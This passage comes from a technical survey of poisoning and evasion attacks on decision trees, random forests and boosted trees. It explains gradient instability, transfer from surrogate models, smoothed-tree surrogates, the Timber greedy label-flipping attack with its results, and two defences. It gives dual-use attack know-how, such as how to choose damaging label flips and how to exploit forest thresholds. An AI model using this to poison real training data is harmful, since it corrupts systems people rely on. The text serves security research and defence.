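Breiman also found that methods based on very small changes work poorly for unstable procedures. One of his estimators, which resembles a numerical derivative, adds random noise of size $t$ to the labels, refits the model and measures how far the predictions follow the noise. For subset selection, the variance of the estimate went to infinity as $t$ went to zero, and fairly large noise worked best.

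A rough calculation shows why, and it applies to trees too. Suppose that a change of size $t$ has a probability $ct$ of causing a jump of size $J$, and otherwise does nothing. The estimated slope is then $J/t$ with probability $ct$ and zero the rest of the time. Its average is $cJ$, however small $t$ is, but its variance is approximately

$$ct \left(\frac{J}{t}\right)^2 = \frac{cJ^2}{t},$$

which grows without limit as $t$ shrinks. An attacker who estimates a tree's gradient by making tiny changes and retraining will nearly always measure zero and occasionally get an enormous number. Larger changes give more reliable information, but then the attacker is searching and no longer following a gradient.

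Dwyer and Holte later studied C4.5, a standard tree learner, in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*. They describe such learners as capable of producing drastically different trees from training sets that differ only slightly. In one case on medical data, adding a single example to a training set of 106 nearly doubled the number of decision nodes in the tree.

However, different trees do not necessarily make different predictions. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), which discusses the use of trees in physics, the alternative trees perform equally well when the training sample is large enough, but their performance can vary widely on small samples. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy therefore has to find a jump that lowers it. A targeted attack only needs a jump that changes the prediction for the target.

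Several researchers have tried to measure and reduce instability. *Instability of Decision Tree Classification Algorithms* (Li, 2001) compares two splits by the smallest change in the data that could make the better one worse than the other. In the ten-message example, that change is one flipped label. This measure is close to what an attacker needs to know, because it shows how much the data must change to replace a split.

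More recent work is mostly aimed at other users. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) considers hospitals that retrain a tree as patient records accumulate and don't want its rules to change each time. *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* proposes learners whose trees change little on average when the data change slightly. An average is the right measure for random errors. In the ten-message example, a random flip changes the root one time in ten, but an attacker who knows the data would always choose the flip that changes it.

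In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) made use of the instability of trees by training many of them on random resamples of the data and letting them vote. This lowered the error rate of classification trees by 6% to 77%, depending on the dataset. The method, called bagging, can slightly increase the error of a stable learner. Random forests build on it.

### Thresholds that move

Some parts of a tree do respond smoothly to the training data. Many implementations place a threshold halfway between the two neighbouring training values it separates. If the largest transaction on the left is \$40 and the smallest on the right is \$60, the threshold is \$50. An attacker who changes the \$40 row to \$44 moves the threshold to \$52, so the derivative of the threshold with respect to that value is ½.

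The hypergradient is still zero. The attacker computes it by multiplying this ½ by the derivative of the validation error with respect to the threshold, and that derivative is zero unless a validation row lies exactly at \$50. The move from \$50 to \$52 matters only for transactions between those two amounts. A fraudster with a \$51 transaction might benefit, but would find this out by checking which side of the threshold the transaction falls on, not by differentiating.

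With unlimited validation data, the error would change smoothly, since a small shift in the threshold would always reclassify some transactions. Even then, the attacker could not gain much, because only the two rows next to the threshold determine its position at each node, and the threshold can move only within the gap between them and their neighbours. If a row moves past its neighbours, either another row replaces it next to the threshold or the counts on the two sides change, and the learner may choose a different split.

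### The gradient in gradient boosting

Gradient-boosted trees are trained with gradients $g_i$, but these are taken with respect to the model's scores on the training rows. The learner holds the features and labels constant while computing them, so they don't measure how the finished model would change if someone altered a row.

Boosted trees do have a limited derivative with respect to the training data. Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, separate training into choosing the structure of each tree and setting the values in its leaves. The structure either stays the same or changes abruptly, while the leaf values vary smoothly. If the structure stays fixed and row $i$ in a leaf receives a little extra weight $\varepsilon_i$, the leaf value $w^*$ changes at the rate

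$$\frac{dw^*}{d\varepsilon_i} = -\,\frac{g_i + h_i\, w^*}{\sum_j h_j + \lambda},$$

where the sum covers the rows in the leaf, and the scores from earlier trees do not change.

Suppose a leaf in the first tree holds eight spam messages and two legitimate ones, each with a current spam probability of 0.5, and let $\lambda = 1$. Under the logistic loss, $g_i$ is −0.5 for spam and 0.5 for legitimate mail, and $h_i$ is 0.25 for both. The leaf value is 3/3.5, or 0.857. By the formula, extra weight on a spam message raises the leaf value at a rate of 0.082, and extra weight on a legitimate message lowers it at a rate of 0.204. Flipping a spam label replaces one spam message with a legitimate one, so the leaf value should fall by 0.082 + 0.204 = 0.286. Recalculating it with seven spam messages and three legitimate ones gives 0.571, which matches the predicted fall exactly.

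The flip also changes the scores of every other message in the leaf, and therefore their gradients in the next tree. Those changes affect further leaves in later trees. Sharchilev and colleagues can follow the effect through the whole ensemble, still assuming that no split changes.

This derivative has two limitations for an attacker. First, it covers weights and labels but not features. With the tree's structure fixed, a leaf's value depends on which rows are in the leaf, not on where in the leaf they lie, so moving a poison row slightly within its leaf has no effect. Second, real poisoning involves whole rows and can change the structure, which the derivative treats as fixed.

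Sharchilev and colleagues tested how much this matters on the Adult census dataset. They separated the training rows whose removal changed the tree structure from those whose removal did not, and sampled 2,000 of each. They then ranked the rows by their influence on a test prediction, once by recalculating only the leaf values and once by full retraining. The agreement between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for rows that left the structure unchanged and 0.10 for rows that changed it.

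In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) retrained boosted trees without each training row in turn and ranked the rows by how much their removal increased the loss on a test example. Removing the top row did more damage than removing the first choice of any other method. On average, though, removing the top two rows did less damage than removing only the top one, because the first removal changed the structure of the trees and the effect measured for the second row no longer applied. Estimates that ignore structural changes picked more damaging groups of rows, so even a limited derivative can help an attacker choose which rows to poison.

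### Soft trees, nearest neighbours and rule lists

A soft tree replaces the yes-or-no test with a gradual one. It sends a share

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_f - v)/T}}$$

of each example to the right and the rest to the left, then averages the leaves by these shares. The parameter $T$ controls how gradual the split is. A soft tree of fixed size has useful derivatives with respect to its inputs and parameters, and an attacker can treat it much like a small neural network, or use it as a surrogate for an ordinary tree. As $T$ approaches zero, the soft split turns into a hard one. The slope at the threshold is $1/(4T)$, which grows without limit, while everywhere else it falls to zero.

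GradTree, a method from Marton and colleagues, trains trees with hard splits by gradient descent. It uses the hard splits to compute predictions, but when it computes derivatives it leaves out the rounding step and differentiates the smooth function underneath, a technique called a straight-through operator. The finished tree is a step function of its input, like any other decision tree, but it is trained by gradient updates to a fixed list of parameters. An attacker could try to differentiate through this training, although the substituted derivatives are not the true slopes of the hard tree.

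The usual obstacle to gradient-based poisoning therefore comes from how trees are normally trained as well as from their shape. Training trees by gradient descent is still uncommon in practice. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, extends the method to ensembles but acknowledges that greedy procedures remain the most widely used way to learn trees.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers show most clearly that a zero derivative offers no protection. They classify an input by majority vote among the labels of the *k* closest training rows. Moving a training row slightly usually changes no vote, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Breiman also counted these methods as stable. But an attacker who can insert copies of the target with a false label can change its classification without a training run, a search or a derivative. One copy is enough when *k* = 1, and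 (*k* + 1)/2 copies are always enough for larger odd values of *k*.

Rule lists behave much more like trees. They consist of ordered if-then rules, and the first rule that applies to an input determines the prediction. A greedy learner chooses each rule from a finite set of candidates, using only the rows that no earlier rule covers. A small change in the data usually leaves the list unchanged, but if it replaces an early rule, the learner chooses all the later ones using different rows.

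### Why extreme feature values have little effect

In the ridge regression example, the poison point did the most damage at $x = 10.6$, far outside the clean data at 1 and 2. A linear model multiplies each feature value by a weight, so a distant point can have a large effect on the fitted weight. With the poison there, the model's prediction at $x = 3$ fell from 2.5 to about −0.14.

A regression tree trained on the same three points first separates the poison from the two clean points, because that split leaves the smallest squared error. This grouping is best whether the poison lies at 10.6 or at 10 million, since the order of the points is the same. With the poison at 10.6, the threshold is 6.3, halfway between 2 and 10.6. An input of 3 falls on the clean side, and a fully grown tree predicts 2, as it would without the poison.

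The attacker would do better with a less extreme value, such as 3.5, which puts the threshold at 2.75 and changes the prediction at 3 to −1. The poison works best close to the inputs whose predictions the attacker wants to change.

Trees resist extreme features in this way, but not extreme labels. A leaf in a regression tree predicts the mean of its labels, so one label of −1,000 can shift the prediction a lot. In classification, the attacker can't exaggerate a label because each row counts as one vote for one class.

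Gradient ascent against a linear model tends to push poisoned rows outwards, because their effect grows with distance. Moving a row further out has no extra effect on a tree once the row is past the most extreme clean value. Poison optimised for a linear model may therefore be much less effective when the victim trains a forest on it.

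## Whether poison made for another model works on a forest

An attacker who can't differentiate a forest can compute poison on a differentiable model and add it to the forest's training data. The poison probably loses some of its strength, because extreme feature values have little effect on trees. But it also carries false labels, and a forest learns from those regardless of which model the poison was computed on. Few researchers have run poisoning experiments to measure how much damage remains.

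### Three quantities behind transfer

Demontis and colleagues define the transfer of a poisoning attack as the validation loss of the target after it has trained on poison computed on the surrogate. Suppose the attacker starts with a poison row $x$ and moves it by a short step $\hat\delta$. The target's loss is then approximately

$$L(x + \hat\delta) \approx L(x) + \hat\delta^{\top} \nabla_x L,$$

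where $\nabla_x L$ is the target's hypergradient. The attacker doesn't know it and follows the surrogate's hypergradient $\nabla_x \hat L$ instead. If the step has length $\varepsilon$, the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \, \frac{(\nabla_x \hat L)^{\top} \nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x \hat L \rVert} = \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two hypergradients. For example, let the target's hypergradient be (2, 0), the surrogate's (3, 4) and the step length 0.1. The attacker moves the row by (0.06, 0.08), which raises the target's loss by 0.12. A white-box attacker would move it by (0.1, 0) and raise the loss by 0.2.

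Two of the three quantities appear in this formula. The size of the target's gradient, $\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert$, limits what any attacker can achieve with a short step. The alignment of the two gradients, $\cos\theta$, is the share of that maximum that the transferred attack achieves, 0.6 in the example. The third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, is the variance of that loss at the attack point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot from sample to sample, the peak that the attacker found may be specific to one sample and may not exist in the target.

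A forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the alignment is undefined there, because computing the cosine would mean dividing by zero. The attacker can still calculate the variability, because it depends only on the surrogate, but it measures how stable the surrogate's peaks are, not whether the forest shares them. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient sizes or variability across different learning algorithms, so these numbers could not rank a forest against a support vector machine even if the forest's gradient were not zero.

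For tiny steps, the formula is right that moving the poison can't harm a forest further. But an attack takes about a hundred steps and can carry a row past many thresholds, where the linear approximation no longer holds. Attackers also usually start from a real example with the wrong label, and $L(x)$ already includes any harm that row does before it moves. To find out what the gradient adds against a forest, a researcher would have to compare the optimised poison with the same mislabelled rows left where they started.

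### Poisoned digits and faces

Demontis and colleagues ran the main test of gradient-based poison on forests. The task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 500 training images, 1,000 validation images for computing the attack, and 1,000 test images. The attacker added 125 poisoned images to the 500 clean ones, making 20% of the training data poison. The researchers averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

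The surrogates were linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and SVMs with a radial basis function kernel, which can have curved decision boundaries. The researchers trained each with strong and with weak regularisation. The targets included all of these models, several neural networks and two random forests of 100 trees each, one with a maximum depth of six and the other with no depth limit.

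The forests were "quite robust", which Demontis and colleagues call surprising. Neural networks also held up well, but only against poison from the strongly regularised linear surrogates. The researchers suggest that both kinds of model may be robust because models with a large capacity can fit outlying examples without changing how they classify the rest of the training data. A deep tree can do this by giving a strange image its own leaf.

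This explanation fits the networks better than the forests. The poison made on strongly regularised surrogates was visibly distorted, so a flexible model could treat it as outliers. But the poison made on weakly regularised surrogates differed only minimally from the original digits, and Demontis and colleagues describe the forests as robust without excluding this case. An ordinary-looking 8 labelled as a 9 lies among the other 8s, where it is harder to isolate. Capacity also can't fully explain the shallow forest's robustness, because a tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves, too few to give each of 125 poisoned images its own.

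Voting among the trees probably explains part of the forest's resistance. If the poison barely moved from its starting point, it amounted to a batch of wrong labels, and forests tolerate a moderate amount of random label noise. In that case, the gradient contributed little, and the experiment mostly measured how well a forest copes with mislabelled images.

A second poisoning test used photographs of six famous people. The models trained on only 300 images to distinguish the person with the most pictures from the other five. Demontis and colleagues report the same main findings, although strongly and weakly regularised surrogates no longer differed clearly.

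In the experiments on other targets, poison transferred best when the surrogate was regularised about as strongly as the target, and alignment mattered more than variability. In some cases, poison made for a surrogate did more damage than a white-box attack, because the surrogate's smoother loss helped the attacker find a better local maximum. An attacker targeting a forest can't do much with these findings, since no setting of a linear model corresponds to the depth of a tree.

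The results cover a narrow range of conditions. Both datasets were small sets of images, whereas organisations mostly use forests on tables whose columns hold very different kinds of data. The targets did not include boosted trees. The surrogates were all linear or kernel models, with no tree-like models among them. Demontis and colleagues left out neural surrogates because availability attacks on neural networks were then an unsolved problem.

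They also tested only availability attacks. Even if a forest withstands those, an attacker may still be able to make it mispredict one chosen input. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a single poison row changed a forest's prediction for at least 94% of the targets on each of five datasets, but changed logistic regression's prediction for at most 5%.

### Forests under transferred evasion

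The same researchers found that forests can be easy to evade. Very small changes to the test images, computed on most of the other models, were enough to fool them. The experiment again used 8s and 9s, with forests of 30 trees, 5,900 training images for the target and another 5,900 for the surrogate. The surrogates now included neural networks.

Demontis and colleagues examined the trees to find out why. One node classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and as a 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, a change too small to see. The threshold came from values in the training data, and when a pixel is nearly always black in one class, such a threshold ends up very close to 0. The attack changed almost every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross some threshold on every path through every tree.

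On Android malware, the forests were much more robust. Each app was described by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features but not remove any, because removing one might break the malware. With so few changes, the attack was unlikely to affect all the trees.

Forests thus resisted transferred poison on the same pair of digits where transferred evasion had succeeded against them. One reason is that an evasion attacker moves the input after the thresholds are set, so pushing it past a threshold changes a tree's vote. A poisoning attacker alters a training row before the learner sets the thresholds, and that row is one of several hundred that determine the information gain of each split. A slight shift in one pixel of one training image will therefore rarely change which split the learner chooses.

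### Poison computed on a neural network

Poison made with a neural surrogate can ruin a forest if the attacker controls enough of the data. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, altered every image in a training set of handwritten digits by up to 0.3 per pixel and left the labels correct. This much control is realistic in the situation they had in mind, where an organisation releases data for review or research but doesn't want recipients to train a working model on it.

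They trained a second network, the generator, which takes an image and outputs the noise to add to it. They first trained an ordinary convolutional network on noisy images and recorded its parameters at each step. Then they repeated each step from the recorded parameters and adjusted the generator so that the network would do worse on clean images after that step. This method differentiates through one training step at a time instead of the whole run.

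The convolutional network's accuracy on clean test images fell from 99.3% to 0.25%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. Feng and colleagues then trained other models, including an SVM and a random forest of 300 trees, on the same altered images, and those models also performed poorly.

This poison transferred when that of Demontis and colleagues mostly did not, and the obvious difference is the budget, at 100% of the training data compared with 20%. The noise also works differently, by acting as a clue to the label that is easier to learn than the shape of the digit. When Feng and colleagues gave the trained network the noise alone, it still predicted the correct label 95% of the time.

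A tree can also learn such a clue. Suppose the attacker brightens one corner pixel in every 8 and leaves it black in every 9. A split on that pixel separates the two classes perfectly and has the highest possible information gain, so any tree that can use the pixel will put it at the root. In clean test images the pixel is always black, so the tree classifies everything as a 9. The noise in real attacks is spread over many pixels, but it probably misleads a forest in a similar way. This kind of poison works on both learners because both favor the most predictive feature, so it doesn't need aligned gradients. The attacker does have to reach most of the rows, because every clean 8 with a black corner pixel lowers the information gain of the false clue.

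Poison transfers between models more easily on images than on tables. *UTOPIA* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies unlearnable examples, which are data altered so that unauthorised training on them fails. It reports that existing methods transfer poorly to tabular data, where columns mix numbers with categories and predictions depend mostly on a few features. Its own method hides a clue in redundant, less important features and disturbs the important ones. This brings unauthorised models close to random guessing and, by the paper's account, transfers well across architectures. That claim concerns architectures in general, so it is only indirect evidence about forests.

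### Trees as surrogates

A linear model is a poor stand-in for a forest, so a determined attacker would look for a better one. The natural candidate is a differentiable tree, which the attacker can get either by smoothing a finished tree or by training one with gradient descent from the start.

Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, smooth trained forests and boosted trees to evade them. In the resulting soft trees, the parameter $T$, which controls how gradual a split is, equals $\tau \sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the feature in the training data and $\tau$ is a temperature the attacker chooses. An input's weight in a leaf is the product of the shares along the path to that leaf.

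The temperature can be too low or too high. Take a threshold of \$50 on a transaction amount with a standard deviation of \$20. At $\tau = 0.1$, a \$45 transaction sends 7.6% of its weight to the upper side, so the attacker can tell that raising the amount will have an effect. At $\tau = 0.01$, the share is practically zero and the slope vanishes again. At a high temperature, the smoothed model no longer agrees with the real one, so examples that the smoothed model misclassifies may be classified correctly by the real one. In the tests, 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001, while a temperature of 1 did badly on a credit dataset.

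This method works for evasion. On the Adult census dataset, it lowered a forest's accuracy from 78% to 7% when it could move each feature by up to 20 percentile ranks. Random changes within the same limits lowered accuracy only to 44%. A search method that uses no gradients lowered it to 8% but took over a hundred times as long.

Castiglione and colleagues smooth a forest that has already been trained, which gives them derivatives with respect to its inputs. A poisoner needs derivatives with respect to the training rows, and smoothing supplies these only in part. Suppose the attacker keeps the splits fixed and recomputes each leaf value as a weighted average of the training labels,

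$$v_\ell = \frac{\sum_i q_\ell(x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i q_\ell(x_i)},$$

where $q_\ell(x_i)$ is the weight of row $i$ in leaf $\ell$. The leaf value now changes smoothly when a row moves:

$$\nabla_{x_i} v_\ell = \frac{y_i - v_\ell}{\sum_j q_\ell(x_j)}\; \nabla q_\ell(x_i).$$

Suppose a leaf has a total weight of 10 and a spam share of 0.8, and a poison row labelled "legitimate" (0) lies exactly on the threshold that leads into it. If the row's weight in the leaf rises by 0.25 per additional link in the message, the leaf's spam share falls by 0.02 per link. The attacker can use this slope to work out which way to move the row, whereas in an ordinary tree the derivative would be zero.

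This still treats the splits as fixed, although the most damaging poison changes them. The influence estimates of Sharchilev and colleagues had the same weakness and were nearly useless for rows that altered a tree's structure.

An attacker can include the splits by training the surrogate tree with gradient descent. In the GradTree method of Marton and colleagues, every node stores a weight and a threshold for each feature and splits on the feature with the largest weight. The straight-through operator also passes gradients through this choice, so training can gradually raise another feature's weight until the node splits on that feature instead. A tree of depth six on 20 features has 63 internal nodes, so the attacker has to track 2,520 weights and thresholds through training.

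There are at least two reasons to doubt that the resulting poison would be strong. First, the attack would be affected by the error in GradTree's substituted derivatives at every training step. The larger problem is that the victim grows its trees greedily, so they may differ from GradTree's. On a small dataset of heart attack patients, the greedy learner split first on a score for heart wall motion, while GradTree split first on whether there was fluid around the heart and used the score one level below. There is no particular reason to expect poison designed to disturb one of these first splits to disturb the other.

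Single trees are unstable, so they also have high variability by the measure Demontis and colleagues use. A smoothed forest would be a steadier surrogate than one tree, but it would take more computation.

No published poisoning attack seems to use a smoothed or gradient-trained tree as its surrogate. Calzavara and colleagues described their 2024 attack, Timber, as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees, and it works by retraining parts of the tree. A tree surrogate would probably work better than a linear one against a forest, but it is unknown whether it would do serious damage within a realistic budget.

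### Recent tests with neural surrogates

Newer studies have transferred attacks from neural networks to forests, mostly for evasion. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained a forest and a neural network on 1.2 million records of network traffic, divided into normal traffic and eleven types of attack. They then computed evasion examples on the neural network, moving each feature by 0.01 standard deviations. These examples lowered the neural network's accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5% and the forest's from 99.98% to 26.8%.

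The attack did twenty times more damage to the forest than to the surrogate network, which is unexpected for a transferred attack. The forest did about as well as a classifier that labels everything as normal, which would be right on 26.9% of the test records. Ten times as much perturbation hardly changed the result. This suggests that a tiny shift pushed nearly all the attack records across a few critical thresholds. The features included the time of each record, so if the attacks in the recording took place at different times, the forest may have learned to separate them by time. Raj and colleagues don't compare the damage to the forest with the effect of random noise of the same size, so the network's gradients may have contributed little to it.

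Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a 200-tree forest that detects malware. They trained a small neural network to imitate the forest's predictions and computed evasion examples on this network. This requires an attacker who can query the forest. In the attack's best result, the forest misclassified 52.9% of the examples. It already misclassified 11.8% of unaltered files, so the attack added about 41 percentage points.

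An attack that takes one large step did better than one that takes ten small steps, which peaked at 45.2%. Alevcan and colleagues conclude that the iterative attack overfits the surrogate. It may, but its perturbations were also about 21% smaller on average, whereas the one-step attack moves essentially every feature by the full permitted amount. Against a forest, as with the digits, larger changes are an advantage in themselves because they are more likely to cross a threshold in many trees at once.

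Neither result can be carried over to poisoning, because both depend on thresholds that stay fixed while the attacker changes an input, and a poisoned forest learns its thresholds after the attacker has changed the data. The results do show that a forest's lack of a gradient doesn't stop attacks computed on another model. Attackers with direct access to the forest also have other options. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) lists a purely gradient-based evasion attack as not applicable to forests and XGBoost, but a broader attack cut a forest's accuracy on a dataset of web addresses from 95.9% to 48.3%.

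Average success rates are also of limited use to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, computed 100,000 evasion examples on one neural network and tried them on 100 others that differed only in their random starting weights. They conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the target's internal parameters can't reliably predict whether a particular example will transfer. The same may be true of forests, since their training is also random.

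An attacker with data similar to the victim's can reduce this uncertainty by training several forests on the poisoned set and measuring how much worse they perform. The differentiable surrogate then becomes optional, because the attacker can test any candidate poison directly on forests and keep whichever does the most damage.

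## Attacks that search by retraining instead of following a gradient

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can still poison a tree by trial and error, changing the data, retraining the tree and measuring the result. But nobody can test every possible change, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels to flip among 1,000 rows.

A greedy search instead chooses one flip at a time. The attacker flips the label of one row, retrains the tree, measures its accuracy and restores the label. After trying every row, they make the most harmful flip permanent and start another round. With *n* rows and a budget of *k* flips, this takes *nk* retrainings, or 10,000 in the example. That is manageable for small datasets, but Calzavara and colleagues calculate that 5,000 rows and 500 flips would require training 2.5 million trees. With early stopping, the attacker saves time by accepting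 the first flip that lowers accuracy. If they find one after testing a tenth of the rows on average, the total falls to 250,000 trees.

A greedy search can miss flips that work only in combination, such as the 72 that replaced the root in the earlier 1,000-message example.

### Retraining only part of the tree

Most of this retraining repeats earlier work. A flipped label affects only the nodes that its row passes through, and at most of those nodes the learner would choose the same split as before. Timber, an attack by Calzavara and colleagues, works out in advance where a flip could change a split and retrains the tree only from that node down.

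A row is stable at a node if flipping its label would leave the node's best split unchanged. Information gain depends only on the label counts on each side of a split, so for any one split there are only four kinds of flip, depending on whether the label is positive or negative and whether the row falls on the left or the right. In an example from the Timber paper, a node holds 11 rows and its best split has a gain of 0.16.

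| Flipped label | Left side | Right side | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 positive, 1 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.16 |
| Positive, on the left | 3 positive, 2 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.05 |
| Negative, on the left | 5 positive, 0 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.44 |
| Positive, on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive, 5 negative | 0.31 |
| Negative, on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 3 positive, 3 negative | 0.07 |

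Timber calculates the same four values for every other candidate split and compares them. Suppose flipping a positive label on the left of another split would give that split a gain of 0.10. If the row is also on the left of the current best split, the same flip would lower that split's gain to 0.05. Every positive row on the left of both splits is therefore unstable at this node. In the earlier example with ten messages, nine are stable at the root.

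Finding the stable rows takes little extra work because the learner already counts the labels on each side of every candidate split. Timber only has to compute up to five gains per split instead of one. Calzavara and colleagues built this step into the tree-growing code of scikit-learn, a machine learning library.

To test a flip, Timber follows the row down from the root until it reaches a node where the row is unstable. It then retrains the part of the tree below that node, using only the rows that reach it. If 400 of the tree's 1,000 training rows reach that node, Timber retrains on those 400 and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. If the row is stable all the way down, Timber recalculates only its leaf. The result is the same tree that full retraining would produce, so Timber finds the same flips as the ordinary greedy search in less time.

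The version with early stopping also tests the rows in a different order. It scores each row by the share of the training data at the first node where the row is unstable, which is 0.4 in the example above. Timber starts with the lowest scores because those flips take the least time to test, and it often finds a harmful flip before it reaches the slower ones.

When no single flip lowers accuracy, Timber makes the flip that raises it least, because the changed tree may offer better targets in the next round. This helps it get past some stretches where individual flips have no effect, but it still chooses flips one at a time.

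### Why the method suits forests but not boosted trees

The trees in a random forest are independent, so Timber can find the stable rows in each tree separately. It tests a flip by retraining the affected part of every tree and measuring the accuracy of the whole forest. A row's score for the forest is the average of its scores in the individual trees. If the attacker retrains all the trees in parallel, the highest score is a better measure, because the slowest tree determines how long the test takes.

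In a boosted ensemble, one flipped label can change every later tree. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that retraining only parts of trees would save little time, and they leave boosted trees to future work.

The four-flip shortcut also stops working after the first tree. A boosting learner ranks splits by sums of the gradients $g_i$ and second derivatives $h_i$, which depend on each row's current score. Two spam messages on the same side of a split can have different scores, so flipping one label may have a different effect from flipping the other. At worst, the attacker has to check the flip for every row separately.

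### Results on four forests

Calzavara and colleagues tested Timber on four binary tabular datasets. Musk2 describes molecules, Wine contains chemical measurements, Breast-Cancer contains medical measurements, and Spambase contains emails. They used 80% of each dataset for training and tuned a forest on the clean data. They then flipped between 1% and 10% of the training labels, retrained the forest with the same settings, and evaluated it on the remaining 20%. The attacker could only flip positive labels, such as spam, to negative.

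They measured the damage mainly with the F1 score, which combines missed positives and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of positive examples the forest labels correctly, $FP$ the number of negatives it labels positive, and $FN$ the number of positives it labels negative. A perfect classifier scores 1. These were the scores with 10% of the training labels flipped:

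| Dataset | Rows | Trees | Clean F1 | F1 after Timber | F1 with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Breast-Cancer | 569 | 14 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The full search was stronger on three of the four datasets. Early stopping did better on Musk2. This can happen because both versions are greedy, and picking the best flip in one round doesn't always lead to the best set of flips.

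The fall on Musk2 looks large partly because the budget is a share of all labels, and only 15% of the molecules are positive. Flipping 10% of all labels, all of them positive, therefore relabels about two-thirds of the positive class. Accuracy fell only from 96% to 88%, because most molecules are negative and the forest still classified those correctly. Together, the two measures imply that the poisoned forest missed about three-quarters of the positive molecules. On Spambase, where 39% of the messages are spam, the same budget covers about a quarter of the spam labels, and accuracy fell from 94% to 81%.

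Timber, which chooses its flips carefully, did more damage on every dataset than two black-box attacks that choose all their flips in one step without looking at the trees. Entropy scores each row with a measure based on entropy, while K-Medoids divides the rows into two clusters and chooses the flips by distance. Both finish within seconds. On Musk2, Entropy still lowered the F1 score to 0.49, so an attacker who knew nothing about the forest could cause most of the drop seen on that dataset. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips but left out the results because the attack performed poorly.

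Generic label flipping can do very little damage to a forest. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels lowered a forest's accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points on handwritten digits and 0.2 points on pictures of clothing. Two linear models lost considerably more. The Timber results come from different data and a different attack, so comparing them with these doesn't measure how much choosing the flips helps. Still, the comparison suggests that a forest's resistance to generic flips is a poor guide to the damage a well-informed attacker could do.

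Partial retraining saved the most time on the larger datasets with many features. The researchers ran each attack with 16 parallel threads and a ten-hour limit.

| Dataset | Ordinary greedy search | Timber | Greedy search, early stopping | Timber, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
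| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast-Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

Timber saved little on Wine because more than 70% of the dataset's rows had an average score of at least 0.5, meaning that at least half the training data usually passed through the first split that a flip might change. This is a little surprising, since one label among thousands should rarely matter so high in the tree. But many of these changes may be minor, because Timber counts a split as new even if the learner only moves the threshold from one value to the next and the predictions hardly change.

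### Two defences

The researchers also tested whether two defences could undo the damage. The first tries to correct the labels before training. For each row, it checks the 4, 8 or 12 nearest rows, and if a large enough share of them have the same label, it gives the row that label. The second is a form of bagging, a method that can also support proofs of robustness. It uses a hash function to form between 5 and 40 subsets of the training data, each with 2.5% to 20% of the rows, then trains a separate forest on each subset and combines their predictions by voting.

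For both defences, Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best F1 score on validation data, which favours the defender. The scores below are again for a budget of 10%.

| Dataset | Clean | Timber: no defence | Timber: corrected labels | Timber: bagging | Early stopping: corrected labels | Early stopping: bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
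| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On average, the F1 score remained 0.17 below its clean value after label correction and 0.16 below it after bagging. Both defences worked well on Breast-Cancer, but that dataset is so easy that a tree with a single split reaches 0.95. The gap was largest on Musk2, where the F1 score stayed at least 0.32 below its clean value. Label correction assumes that most of a row's neighbours have the right label, which is probably false when the attacker has flipped two-thirds of the positive class.

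Timber selected its label flips using the undefended forest. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead search for flips by measuring accuracy after the defence is applied, and could do more damage than these tests found. That search would take longer, because flipping one row's label could change the corrected labels of its neighbours.

### How far the Timber results reach

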